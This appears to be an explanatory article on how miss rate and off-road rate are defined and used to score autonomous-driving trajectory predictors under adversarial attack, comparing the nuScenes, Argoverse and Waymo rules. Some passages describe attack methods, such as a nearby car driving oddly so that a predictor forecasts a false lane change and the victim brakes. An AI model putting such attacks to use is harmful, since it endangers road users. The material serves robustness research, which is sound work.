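# Miss rate and off-road rate as measures of trajectory predictors under adversarial perturbation

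## What a trajectory predictor does, and what average distance error hides

A trajectory predictor is the component of a self-driving car that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car's planner uses that forecast to choose the car's own path. Researchers score predictors mainly by the distance in metres between the predicted positions and the road user's actual positions. Since 2022 they have also tested predictors adversarially, by making small, deliberate changes to the input and measuring how much worse the forecast becomes.

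These tests often use two other measures besides the distance errors. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no scored forecast stays within a set distance, commonly 2 metres, of the true path. The off-road rate is the share of forecasts that leave the road surface. Papers differ in exactly how they count each.

### The prediction task

In the public nuScenes dataset's prediction task, the predictor receives two seconds of each road user's history and must forecast the next six seconds. At two positions a second, it receives four past positions and predicts twelve future ones for each road user. Researchers score the forecast against the road user's actual path, which is also in the recording. On the road, the predictor runs again at every time step, so the planner always works from a fresh forecast.

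Trajectory predictors rarely take only past positions as input. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model, tested on nuScenes, that takes the position, speed, acceleration and turning rate of every road user in a rectangle around the target vehicle. The rectangle extends 40 m ahead, 10 m behind and 25 m to each side. The model also takes an overhead map of the same rectangle, marking the lanes and their direction of travel, the pavements, the crossings and the drivable area (the surface on which vehicles may drive).

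A car approaching a junction may turn left or go straight, and its motion over the last two seconds is often not enough to tell which. Most current predictors therefore output several alternative paths, called modes, rather than one, and assign a probability to each. The model of Messaoud and colleagues outputs sixteen modes.

The planner then searches for a smooth path that avoids collisions with the predicted positions. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the forecast feeds into decisions to brake, accelerate or change lanes. It adds that a planner at an intersection needs forecasts of every plausible manoeuvre, because it has to act before the actual manoeuvre is clear.

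Three datasets recur in the attack studies:

- nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, which its makers picked by hand for interesting traffic and, as Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) recount in *nuScenes Revisited*, published with detailed maps that made it stand out for forecasting.
- Argoverse, which Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Argoverse*, holds 324,557 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami at ten positions a second, also with maps, and its forecasting task gives two seconds and asks for the next three.
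- Apolloscape, the subject of a Baidu competition that Zhang, Ma and Yang (2020) review in *CVPR 2019 WAD Challenge on Trajectory Prediction and 3D Perception*, holds urban rush-hour traffic at two positions a second, gives three seconds and asks for three, and has no map, so nobody can compute an off-road rate on it.

### ADE, FDE and best-of-k scoring

Write $y_t$ for the true position at future step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted one, with $T$ steps in all ($T = 12$ on nuScenes). The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

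$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert$$

ADE and FDE are both in metres, and papers normally report their means over all test cases. FDE tends to be larger because errors grow with time. A baseline that keeps the vehicle's speed and heading constant has an ADE of 4.61 m and an FDE of 11.21 m on nuScenes.

With several modes the formulas need a rule for which path to score. The usual rule takes the $k$ most probable modes and keeps only the closest one:

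$$\text{minADE}_k = \min_{i \le k} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^{(i)}_t - y_t \rVert$$

minFDE$_k$ works the same way with the final distance. The reason for the minimum is fairness. If the car at the junction went straight on, a mode that turned left ends up many metres from the true future, yet it was a reasonable thing to predict, and scoring it as an error would push designers towards models that never mention the left turn.

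However, the score depends heavily on $k$. For the same forecasts, the error of Messaoud and colleagues' model falls from 3.77 m at $k = 1$ to 1.85 m at $k = 5$ and 1.03 m at $k = 15$. The benchmarks also use different values of $k$, 5 and 10 for nuScenes and 6 for Argoverse.

Best-of-k scores also reflect only one path out of an arbitrary number, which Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023) criticise in *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction*. Four of five modes could run through a building without changing minADE$_5$, provided the fifth was accurate. The probabilities don't affect the score once a mode is in the top $k$, so a close path with a probability of 2% gets the same score as one with 90%. The planner, however, receives all the modes and cannot tell which will turn out closest.

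### What an adversarial perturbation changes

The attacks in this literature alter one of two inputs to the predictor. A history perturbation shifts the observed past positions of a vehicle. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who drives a car near the victim along a slightly odd path. The victim's predictor wrongly forecasts a lane change and the victim brakes, which can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. A map perturbation changes the road layout that the predictor receives, for instance by bending a straight road, but keeps the vehicles' motion pattern the same.

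Predictors are sensitive to both kinds of input, though not equally. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues simulated faulty sensors by randomly deleting parts of the input to one nuScenes model. Deleting a fifth of the lane segments raised minADE$_5$ from 1.30 to 1.54 m, while deleting a fifth of the other road users raised it only to 1.32 m. An attacker who chooses what to change, rather than changing it at random, may cause a much larger effect with a much smaller change.

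The perturbation budget limits how far an attack may move each past position. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 metre because lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, which leaves a car in the middle of its lane 1 metre on either side. Within that budget the car stays in its lane and its motion still looks like ordinary driving. A budget of 2 metres would permit a different and easier attack, so an error under attack means little unless the budget is reported with it.

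Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, typically to compute which direction to move each input position to increase the error fastest. A black-box attack can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. *DTP-Attack* (2026) proposes a black-box attack and argues that real attackers often have no access to a model's parameters or gradients. White-box attacks are still useful because they test the model harder. If a black-box attack raises the error only slightly, the predictor may be robust, or the search may have failed to find a damaging input.

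The clean error and the attacked error of a test set with $N$ cases can be put side by side. Let $e(x, y)$ be the error of the forecast from input $x$ against true future $y$ (here left as recorded), let $\delta$ be the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ the budget:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e(x_n, y_n), \qquad \text{attacked} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_n \rVert \le \varepsilon} e(x_n + \delta_n, y_n)$$

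The clean figure describes performance on the traffic in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that ADE, FDE and the off-road rate, as researchers normally use them, all measure average performance on such traffic, whereas an attack searches for the worst input that the allowed perturbations can produce from each recorded one. A predictor can do well on average and badly under attack, since ordinary recordings may contain few damaging inputs.

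The average error a paper reports under attack is a lower bound on the worst case, because no practical search is guaranteed to find the true maximum. It is also still an average. The attack searches for the worst input for each case, and the paper then averages the errors over all cases, so the result hides whatever an average hides on clean data.

### Equal averages, unequal failures

Several groups have checked whether a low average error goes with good driving. Da and colleagues ran 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relation between a predictor's ADE and the performance of the car using it. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared predictors ranging from constant speed to large neural networks, with two planners in a traffic simulator. They found no strong correlation between a predictor's error on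 a fixed dataset and the car's safety, comfort and speed in the simulator.

Tran and colleagues trace most of the gap to the recordings, in which other drivers do not react to what the self-driving car does, as they would on the road. Errors measured inside the simulator, with the predictor supplying the planner's information, correlated strongly with driving performance. Any measure that researchers compute on recordings, including the miss rate and the off-road rate, also leaves out other drivers' reactions, so this finding does not directly support either rate.

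Part of the problem with average distance error comes from the averaging itself, and the rates help with that part. Suppose two predictors are tested on the same ten cases. Predictor A ends 1.0 m from the true position in all ten. Predictor B ends 0.2 m away in nine cases and 8.2 m away in one. The mean final displacement error (FDE) of A is 1.0 m. The mean FDE of B is (9 × 0.2 + 8.2) / 10, which is also 1.0 m. A planner that leaves a reasonable margin around other cars can tolerate A's error in every case, but B's one large error is nearly two car lengths. If a miss is a final error above 2 m, the miss rate is 0% for A and 10% for B.

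Two different attacks on one predictor can produce the same mean FDE. Suppose the predictor's clean FDE is 0.2 m in each of ten cases. One attack raises the FDE to 1.0 m in every case, while another raises it to 8.2 m in one case and leaves the other nine unchanged. Both multiply the mean FDE by five, so they would appear equally strong in a paper that reported only the mean.

An average hides the tail of large errors, which can change much more than the mean. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, counted how often prediction errors exceeded 1 m at one German intersection. When they added information about approaching vehicles and crossings to their model, ADE fell by only about 3%, from 0.190 to 0.184 m, but the number of ADE values above 1 m fell by 33.5%. The difference was smaller for FDE, where the mean fell by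 2% and the number of values above 1 m by 6.3%. All the data come from a single site, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

The miss rate counts the large errors that an average can hide, but it is a coarse measure. With a threshold of 2 m, errors of 2.1 m and 8.2 m each count as one miss, and an attack that raises the error of every forecast from 0.2 m to 1.9 m leaves the rate at zero. This is a reason to report the miss rate alongside the average error rather than instead of it.

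Suppose two single forecasts each have an FDE of 1.5 m. The true path ends in a lane next to the pavement, with the centre of the car 1.2 m from the kerb. The first forecast puts the car 1.5 m further along the lane, so at 50 km/h it arrives about a tenth of a second early. The second puts it 1.5 m to the side, with its centre 0.3 m beyond the kerb, on the pavement, where the car is very unlikely to go. Neither forecast is a miss at the 2 m threshold. Telling them apart requires a check against the map, such as the off-road rate.

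Unlike the other measures, off-road rate needs only the forecast and the map, not the true future. Its accuracy is therefore limited by the map's. The semantic maps of nuScenes are precise to about 10 cm, but Chang and colleagues label Argoverse's drivable area on a 1-metre grid, which is too coarse to reliably place a point 0.3 m past a kerb. Their drivable area also covers everywhere a vehicle could physically drive, legally or not, and can include the shoulder.

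The two rates can therefore rank real models differently from average error. On nuScenes, a predictor called Multipath had a slightly better minADE$_5$ than the model of Messaoud and colleagues (1.78 m compared with 1.85 m), but it had a higher miss rate (78% compared with 60%) and more of its paths left the road (36% compared with 10%). An attack's apparent strength also depends on the measure. The attack in *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) raised general error measures by more than 50% and planning-aware ones by more than 37%.

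Neither rate, though, shows the direction of an error within the road. If a car is in the middle of a 3.7 m lane and the forecast ends 1.9 m to its left, the predicted centre lies just across the line, possibly in the oncoming lane. The planner of an oncoming car would then have reason to brake hard. The forecast doesn't count as a miss, because the error is under 2 m, or as off-road, because the point is on tarmac. An error of 2.5 m to the left would count as a miss, but so would a forecast 2.5 m too far ahead in the correct lane.

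In *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) constructed a head-on encounter in which two forecasts of the approaching vehicle had the same ADE (0.075) and FDE (0.15), but one veered into the self-driving car's path and the other steered away. They found that the sensitivity of the car's planning cost was 0.90 for the first forecast and 0.21 for the second. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) notes that when vehicles are already very close together, the same prediction error can occur with or without a collision.

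A forecast can involve a traffic violation as well as a collision. One that runs the wrong way down a one-way street stays entirely on the road, so the off-road rate does not count it as an error. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues knew of no existing metric that tested compliance with traffic rules, and proposed measuring the share of modes that head into oncoming traffic.

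## How the driving benchmarks define the two rates

Argoverse, like the examples so far, counts a forecast as a miss when its last point is more than 2 metres from the road user's true position. nuScenes requires the forecast to stay within 2 metres at every time step. Waymo's prediction contests, which use its Open Dataset, set separate limits for errors along and across the direction of travel. Definitions of the off-road rate differ even more, and the same forecast can score 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% or 100% depending on the definition.

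### The nuScenes miss rule

Messaoud and colleagues write the nuScenes rule as a formula. Given the $k$ most probable modes and a distance $d$, a case is a miss if

$$\min_{i \le k} \; \max_{1 \le t \le T} \; \lVert \hat{y}^{(i)}_t - y_t \rVert \;\ge\; d$$

For each mode, the formula takes the largest distance between the predicted and true positions over the twelve time steps. It then selects the mode for which this distance is smallest. The case is a miss if that mode's distance is $d$ or more. On nuScenes, $d$ is 2 m.

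Some later papers, including *GC-GAT* (2025) and *An Integrating Comprehensive Trajectory Prediction with Risk Potential Field Method* (2024), count a miss only when the distance exceeds 2 m, rather than when it is 2 m or more. An error of exactly 2 m almost never occurs, so the two definitions give the same rate in practice.

Predictions often fail to stay within 2 m of the true trajectory for six seconds. The baseline that keeps speed and heading constant misses 91% of the nuScenes test cases. Messaoud and colleagues' model misses 60% with $k = 5$ and 46% with $k = 10$. The rate cannot rise as $k$ grows, because an extra mode can turn a miss into a hit but never the reverse. When Messaoud and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of modes and scored every mode, the miss rate fell from 91% with one mode to 40% with sixteen.

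The minADE and the miss result that a paper reports for the same case can come from different modes. Suppose mode A is 0.2 m off for eleven steps and 2.5 m off at the twelfth, while mode B is 1.5 m off throughout. Mode A has the lower average error, so minADE is 0.39 m. But A exceeds the 2 m limit at the last step and B never does, so the case counts as a hit because of B.

*Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (Boulton, Grigore and Wolff, 2020) prints the miss-rate formula with its inequality reversed. The formula gives a case the value 1 if the distance being tested is at most $d$, and 0 otherwise, so its average would be the share of hits. This is almost certainly a misprint. The results table marks lower values as better, and the constant-velocity baseline scores 0.90 on nuScenes, close to the 0.91 in Messaoud and colleagues' table for a near-identical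 baseline. If 0.90 were the share of hits, this baseline, the simplest method in the comparison, would stay within 2 m of the true path for six seconds in nine cases out of ten, which is implausible given its average error of 4.11 m. Anyone who codes the formula as printed gets one minus the miss rate, and a successful attack will then appear to improve the predictor.

### Endpoint rules

The Argoverse leaderboard looks only at the last point. A case is a miss if none of the six scored modes ends within 2 m of the true final position, which is the same as saying that minFDE$_6$ is above 2 m:

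$$\min_{i \le 6} \; \lVert \hat{y}^{(i)}_T - y_T \rVert \;>\; 2 \text{ m}$$

*Argoverse 2* (2023) describes the successor dataset, which has 250,000 forecasting scenarios and five types of moving road user. The dataset keeps the fixed 2 m radius, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in a comparison with Waymo.

The nuScenes rule uses the largest error along a path, which is never smaller than the error at its end. With the same modes, horizon and threshold, every endpoint miss is therefore also a nuScenes miss, and the nuScenes rate is at least as high as the endpoint rate. Errors usually grow with time, so the largest one is usually the last and the two rules agree. The gap between the rates depends on how often the traffic produces forecasts that exceed the threshold partway but end within it, for instance when a car slows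 for a few seconds and then catches up.

Papers do not always use the miss rule that comes with the dataset. Boulton and colleagues applied the nuScenes rule to both nuScenes and Argoverse, with $k = 5$ and a 2 m threshold. A version of the Multipath predictor that adjusts 64 template paths missed 41% of cases on Argoverse and 84% on nuScenes. The rule, threshold and number of scored modes were the same, so the gap comes from differences between the datasets, such as the longer horizon on nuScenes.

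A stricter endpoint rule scores only the most probable mode. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) calls it MR1 and counts a miss when that mode ends more than 2 m from the true position. On unmodified Argoverse scenes, LaneGCN, one of the stronger predictors of its time, had an MR1 of 48.7%, but the closest of its six modes ended an average of 1.08 m from the true position. So the model usually produced a good path but often gave another one a higher probability, which MR1 counts as an error and the leaderboard's rule does not.

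### Waymo's separate limits

In Waymo's contests the predictor receives one second of history and forecasts eight. Waymo checks the forecast at three moments, 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead. At each one it splits the error into a part along the road user's true heading and a part across it, and the case is a hit if any mode is within both limits:

$$|e_{\text{across}}| < s(v)\, L_{\text{across}} \quad \text{and} \quad |e_{\text{along}}| < s(v)\, L_{\text{along}}$$

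(Waymo prints the inequalities without absolute-value signs, but read literally they would then accept an error of any size in the negative direction.) The factor $s(v)$ depends on the road user's speed $v$ at the start of the forecast, in metres per second:

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0.5 & v < 1.4 \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{v - 1.4}{11 - 1.4} & 1.4 \le v \le 11 \\ 1 & v > 11 \end{cases}$$

It halves the limits for anyone slower than a walking pace of 1.4 m/s and leaves them whole above 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page gives the full limits, from which the halved ones follow:

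| Time ahead | Across, above 11 m/s | Along, above 11 m/s | Across, below 1.4 m/s | Along, below 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m | 0.9 m | 1.8 m |
| 8 s | 3.0 m | 6.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |

These limits can be much tighter or much looser than a 2 m radius. A circle of radius 2 m covers 12.6 square metres. Waymo's rectangle covers 2 square metres for a slow pedestrian at 3 seconds, 8 for a fast car at 3 seconds and 72 for a fast car at 8 seconds.

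Splitting the error also makes its direction affect whether a forecast counts as a miss, which a fixed radius ignores. A forecast that ends 1.9 m to the left of a fast car passes the 2 m test but fails Waymo's at 3 seconds, when the sideways limit is 1 m. At 8 seconds that limit is 3 m, so a forecast 2.9 m to the left is a hit, even though it would put a car centred in a 3.7 m lane well into the next one. Waymo's split follows the vehicle's heading rather than the lane, which Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues (2023) address with a lane-based miss rate.

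Waymo's contest has two versions. *Motion Prediction* scores each road user separately, while *Interaction Prediction* scores two jointly and counts a joint forecast as a hit only if it is within the limits for both. Suppose one joint forecast gets car A right and car B wrong, and another gets B right and A wrong. Neither car is a miss when they are scored separately, but the pair is a miss when scored jointly because no single forecast gets both cars right.

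Waymo treats the miss rate as a secondary measure and ranks entries by a measure that also uses the modes' confidence. To compute the ranking measure, Waymo sorts the modes from most to least confident and counts each one outside the limits as a false positive. In Waymo's example, four modes have confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the one at 0.5 is within the limits. This counts as a hit for the miss rate, but the ranking measure's precision is only 50% at the second mode because the more confident first mode is outside the limits.

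### One forecast under four rules

A car is approaching a junction at 12 m/s. The predictor outputs two modes for the next three seconds: a right turn with probability 0.7 and straight on at a steady speed with probability 0.3. The car goes straight on, but slows for a pedestrian and then speeds up again. The straight-on mode's largest error is 2.3 m, at two seconds. By three seconds the car has caught up a little, and the mode ends 1.7 m from the car's true position, 1.6 m too far ahead and 0.6 m to one side. The right-turn mode ends 14 m from the car's true position.

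| Rule | Deciding error | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: every step, both modes | 2.3 m | 2 m | Miss |
| Argoverse: endpoint, both modes | 1.7 m | 2 m | Hit |
| MR1: endpoint, most probable mode | 14 m | 2 m | Miss |
| Waymo at 3 s, both modes | 0.6 m across, 1.6 m along | 1 m across, 2 m along | Hit |

Small changes to the case can change the result on Waymo without changing it on Argoverse. If the car had started at 6.2 m/s with the same errors, Waymo's factor would be 0.75 and its limit along the road 1.5 m, so the case would become a miss on Waymo and stay a hit on Argoverse. If the final error were 1.6 m to the side and 0.6 m ahead, the distance would still be 1.7 m, so the case would stay a hit on Argoverse, but it would be a miss on Waymo at any speed.

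An attack can exploit the same differences. Suppose the predictor had given the straight-on mode a probability of 0.7 and the right turn 0.3 on the clean input, and the perturbation swapped these probabilities without moving either path. Under MR1, the result would change from a hit to a miss. Under the other three rules, it would stay the same, because each scores both modes regardless of their probabilities.

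### From an off-road distance to an off-road rate

The off-road rate goes back to a measure of distance. In *Improving Movement Prediction of Traffic Actors using Off-road Loss and Bias Mitigation* (2019), Niedoba, Cui and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division measured how far a predicted point lay from the nearest drivable point, in metres, with zero for any point on the road. They scored only the most probable mode. For their baseline model, the average distance six seconds ahead was 0.11 m for vehicles going straight and 0.39 m for vehicles turning. These averages don't show how many forecasts left the road.

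Niedoba and colleagues also used a narrower drivable region than the ones in use now. It contained only the lanes that a vehicle could reach from its current position by following the map's lane connections, so a forecast into the oncoming lane counted as off the road. They wanted this because such a forecast can cause more trouble than one on the pavement.

Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, credit Niedoba and colleagues with the off-road rate but describe a different quantity, the fraction of all predicted points that fall outside the road. Deo and Trivedi's version uses a fraction instead of a distance, includes all modes instead of only the most probable one, and on nuScenes uses the map's whole drivable area instead of the reachable lanes. For a second dataset, filmed by drone over the Stanford campus, they labelled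 the images by hand and counted pavements and walkways as permitted ground because many of the people in it are on foot. A forecast along a pavement therefore counts as off-road on nuScenes but not on the Stanford dataset.

The nuScenes benchmark computes off-road rate by counting whole trajectories. *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) defines it most clearly, as the number of predicted trajectories that are not entirely inside the drivable area divided by the total number of predicted trajectories, so a trajectory counts as off-road if even one point is outside. Messaoud and colleagues refer to trajectories that "fall outside" the drivable area, which could be read as only those wholly outside it. *Class-Aware Attention for Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2022) also counts trajectories. *GC-GAT*, evaluated on the same benchmark, instead describes the rate as the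 fraction of the predicted trajectory that goes beyond the drivable area.

The difference in wording matters because the same figures appear under both descriptions. Messaoud and colleagues list nuScenes leaderboard figures as shares of trajectories, with 13% for a predictor called CoverNet and 7% for a version of their own model trained to stay on the road. Deo and Trivedi list the same two figures under a definition that counts points. A leaderboard computes one quantity, so the point-level description cannot be right for those rows. Deo and Trivedi's text leaves it unclear whether that description is right for their own model, listed at 3%.

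Argoverse reports the complement, drivable area compliance (DAC). Boulton and colleagues give the formula, where $n$ is the number of predictions and $n_{\text{offroad}}$ the number that leave the road:

$$\text{DAC} = \frac{n - n_{\text{offroad}}}{n}$$

DAC is one minus the trajectory-level off-road rate, so a DAC of 98% means an off-road rate of 2%, and higher is better. Papers mix up the direction of these metrics too. The benchmarking paper *CRITERIA* (2023) describes both DAC and the off-road rate as the ratio of trajectories *within* the drivable area, which fits only DAC. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* describes DAC as the percentage of predicted positions *outside* the drivable area, which is a point-level off-road rate. A very high or very low value usually shows which direction a paper is using, but a value of 40% or 60%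 under attack may not.

*CRITERIA* also criticises both measures for treating all the road in the scene as drivable, so that a forecast outside the valid lanes passes. Niedoba and colleagues had avoided this by using reachable lanes. Deo and Trivedi added a second measure, the off-yaw metric, which compares the direction of each predicted point with that of the nearest lane and ignores differences below 45° to avoid penalising lane changes. On nuScenes, their model scored 0.04 on this metric and Multipath scored 0.37. The metric is a partial test for wrong-way forecasts and predates the one Carrasco Limeros and colleagues proposed, but it is not part of the nuScenes benchmark, and few papers would have a figure to compare with.

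Hallgarten and colleagues define off-road probability (ORP) as the total probability of all modes with at least one point off the road. On unmodified Argoverse scenes, ORP was 0.7% for LaneGCN and 14.5% for a baseline that extrapolates the vehicle's motion without using the map.

### The same five modes, counted five ways

Suppose a predictor outputs $K$ modes of $T$ points each, where $p_i$ is the probability of mode $i$ and mode 1 is the most probable. Let $o_{i,t} = 1$ if point $t$ of mode $i$ is off the road and 0 otherwise, and let $O_i = 1$ if any point of mode $i$ is off the road and 0 otherwise. As an example, take $K = 5$ and $T = 12$. Four modes stay on the road, and the fifth, which has a probability of 0.02, has its last three points on the sidewalk.

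| What the rate counts | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points | $\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} o_{i,t}$ | 3/60 = 5% |
| Trajectories | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} O_i$ | 1/5 = 20% |
| Probability | $\sum_{i} p_i\, O_i$ | 2% |
| Most probable mode only | $O_1$ | 0% |
| Scenes with any off-road mode | $\max_{i} O_i$ | 100% |

Researchers then average the result over their test cases. The share of points is never higher than the share of trajectories, which is never higher than the share of scenes. The probability-weighted figure can be anywhere from zero to the scene-level share. Map-attack studies report versions of the scene-level and point-level counts as hard and soft off-road rates, respectively.

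Each version of the off-road rate responds to a different kind of change in the forecast. If a forecast is entirely on the road and an attack pushes the last point of every mode over the kerb, the share of off-road trajectories rises from 0 to 100%, while the share of off-road points rises from 0 to 5/60, or 8%. If a stronger attack then pushes every remaining point off the road, the share of trajectories stays at 100% and the share of points rises from 8% to 100%. An attack might also leave the five paths of the original example where they are and raise the probability of the off-road one from 0.02 to 0.6. The shares of points, trajectories and scenes then stay the same, but the probability-weighted rate rises from 2% to 60%, and the rate for the most probable mode rises from 0 to 100%.

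Two different predictors can both average 20% bad trajectories. One has one bad mode out of five in every scene, while the other has five bad modes in a fifth of the scenes and none elsewhere. The scene-level rate is 100% for the first and 20% for the second, but the second is arguably worse because it leaves the planner with no usable forecast in a fifth of the scenes.

The trajectory-level rate also depends on how many modes a model outputs, which is up to 25 in Messaoud and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes. One bad mode is 20% of five trajectories but 4% of 25, so a designer can lower the rate by adding safe, nearly identical paths. Adding them doesn't lower the probability-weighted rate unless they take probability from the bad mode.

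None of the five counts measures how far off the road a forecast goes. Every figure in the table would be the same whether the three stray points were 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0 m past the kerb or ten times as far. Niedoba and colleagues' distance would distinguish the two cases, giving 3.0 m and 30 m for the final point, but only if the stray mode were the most probable one. Here it is not, so their measure gives zero for both.

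### What each rate needs and what it forgives

The miss rate requires a vehicle's true future path but no map, while the off-road rate requires a map but no true future path. The miss rate is therefore difficult to use when an attack changes the road, because the recorded path may no longer fit the new layout. Hallgarten and colleagues create a substitute by bending the recorded path along with the road. The off-road rate still works on an altered road for which nobody has recorded any driving.

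The usual off-road rate is computed without the true future, so it can count a correct forecast as an error. For example, if a real driver turned into a driveway that the map leaves out, a perfect forecast of that turn counts as off the road. Boulton and colleagues note that every vehicle in Argoverse is on the drivable area, so a perfect model would have a DAC of 100%, but this need not hold for other datasets. Niedoba and colleagues allowed for the problem in one of their two training penalties, which applies extra weight to an off-road point only where the real vehicle had stayed on the road.

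With best-of-$k$ scoring, the miss rate, like minADE, depends only on the best mode. The off-road rate counts every mode that leaves the road. If four of five modes leave the road and the fifth follows the true path, the case counts as a hit, but the trajectory-level off-road rate is 80%.

Deo and Trivedi use the miss rate to measure recall, which is whether the set of forecasts contains the path the vehicle took. They use the off-road rate to measure one aspect of precision, which is how many of the forecasts are plausible. They point out that a predictor can achieve good best-of-$k$ scores by spreading its forecasts widely, even if many of them do not follow the road.

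A low off-road rate alone is just as easy to achieve. A predictor that always forecasts a stationary vehicle will never forecast one leaving the road, but it will miss nearly every moving vehicle. Deo and Trivedi came close to this in an experiment that replaced their model's learned motion generator with a rule that follows the planned route at constant speed. The off-road rate on nuScenes fell from 3% to 2%, the best in the comparison, but the miss rate at $k = 5$ rose from 64% to 93%. When they instead removed the planned routes and kept the learned motion, the off-road rate was higher, at 10%, but the miss rate was lower than the constant-speed version's, at 80%.

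An attack can lower the off-road rate while making the forecast worse. Suppose a history perturbation makes a moving car look as if it is stopping, and the predictor forecasts that it will stay in its lane and come to rest. The miss rate rises because the car in fact drives on, but the off-road rate may fall because shorter paths are less likely to leave the road.

### Three different things with one name

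"Off-road rate" can also refer to paths that no predictor produced. If an attacker in a simulator drives slightly oddly beside a self-driving car, a study can report an off-road rate for the attacker's actual path, for the path that the self-driving car's predictor forecasts for the attacker, and for the path that the self-driving car takes in response.

The definitions above all apply the off-road rate to the forecast, where a higher rate under attack means that the attack did more damage. When applied to the attacker's path, the rate is a check on realism. An attack that works only when the attacker drives off the road shows little about ordinary traffic, so a low rate makes the result more convincing. Researchers who generate artificial traffic for simulators also use the rate to test whether the simulated vehicles behave like real ones.

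A high rate for the self-driving car's own path means that the whole system failed, whether the cause was the forecast, the planner or the steering. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, from an older version of that driving simulator's documentation, counts how many times the car leaves the road with more than a threshold area of the vehicle outside it. This is a count of events rather than a percentage of forecasts, and it depends on the vehicle's body, whereas a predictor's score depends on single points. If a predicted point marks the centre of a 1.7 m wide car driving parallel to the kerb, and the point is 0.3 m inside the kerb, about 0.55 m of the car is over the pavement, but the forecast still counts as on the road.

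The dataset's name does not show whether an off-road measure applies to forecasts for other vehicles or to the self-driving car's own path. Fong and colleagues report that nuScenes has become a default dataset for testing planners, although it does not officially support that task, and that researchers have proposed checking whether the car's planned path crosses the road boundary. Planning benchmarks also use the term "drivable area compliance" (DAC), for a score of 0 or 1 on the self-driving car's own path. A DAC of 0.9 on those benchmarks means that the car stayed on the road in 90% of scenarios, whereas on Argoverse it means that 90% of the forecasts for another vehicle did.

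## Zhang et al. (2022): an early attack study that used neither rate

Zhang and colleagues published one of the first adversarial attacks on trajectory predictors, and later studies copied much of their test setup. They reported neither a miss rate nor an off-road rate, which was not unusual. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers on the subject, most of which used ADE and FDE. Zhang and colleagues added measures of the direction in which an attack shifts the forecast. They also reported a different kind of failure rate, based on how often the shift exceeded half a lane's width.

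### Three predictors, three datasets

The study tested three predictors. FQA takes only past positions, GRIP++ adds each vehicle's heading, and Trajectron++ adds vehicle dynamics and, optionally, a map. The datasets were Apolloscape, nuScenes and NGSIM. NGSIM is a motorway dataset with five positions a second, three seconds of history and five seconds to forecast. Only nuScenes came with a map, so Zhang and colleagues ran Trajectron++ there both with and without it, for a total of ten combinations of predictor and dataset. They drew 100 scenarios at random from each dataset. For Trajectron++, they scored only the most probable mode.

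The white-box attack starts from random shifts to one vehicle's past positions and uses the model's gradients to adjust them for up to 100 rounds. The black-box attack improves ten candidate perturbations using only the model's outputs. On Apolloscape, the two did about equally well. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because the attack only has to search over a few two-dimensional positions within tight limits, which is feasible without gradients.

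Both versions require knowing how the other road users will move during the attack, which a real attacker could only guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on GRIP++ in 75 scenarios, using forecasts of those movements instead of the recorded ones. The resulting errors were 95% as large as those with the recorded movements.

Later papers call this attack "search" and use it as a baseline. In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their attack with "search" and adopted Zhang et al.'s 1-metre budget, 100 random scenarios per dataset and scoring of the most probable mode.

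### The 1-metre budget and the physical limits

The lane-width reasoning behind the 1-metre budget covers only sideways shifts, but the budget also allows 1-metre shifts forwards or backwards. The reasoning also assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. A car driving 0.5 m left of centre would cross the line if an attack moved it another metre to the left. Later work has nevertheless kept the 1-metre budget. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022) used it to train more robust predictors, and Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, used it as the largest of three budgets, after 0.25 and 0.5 m.

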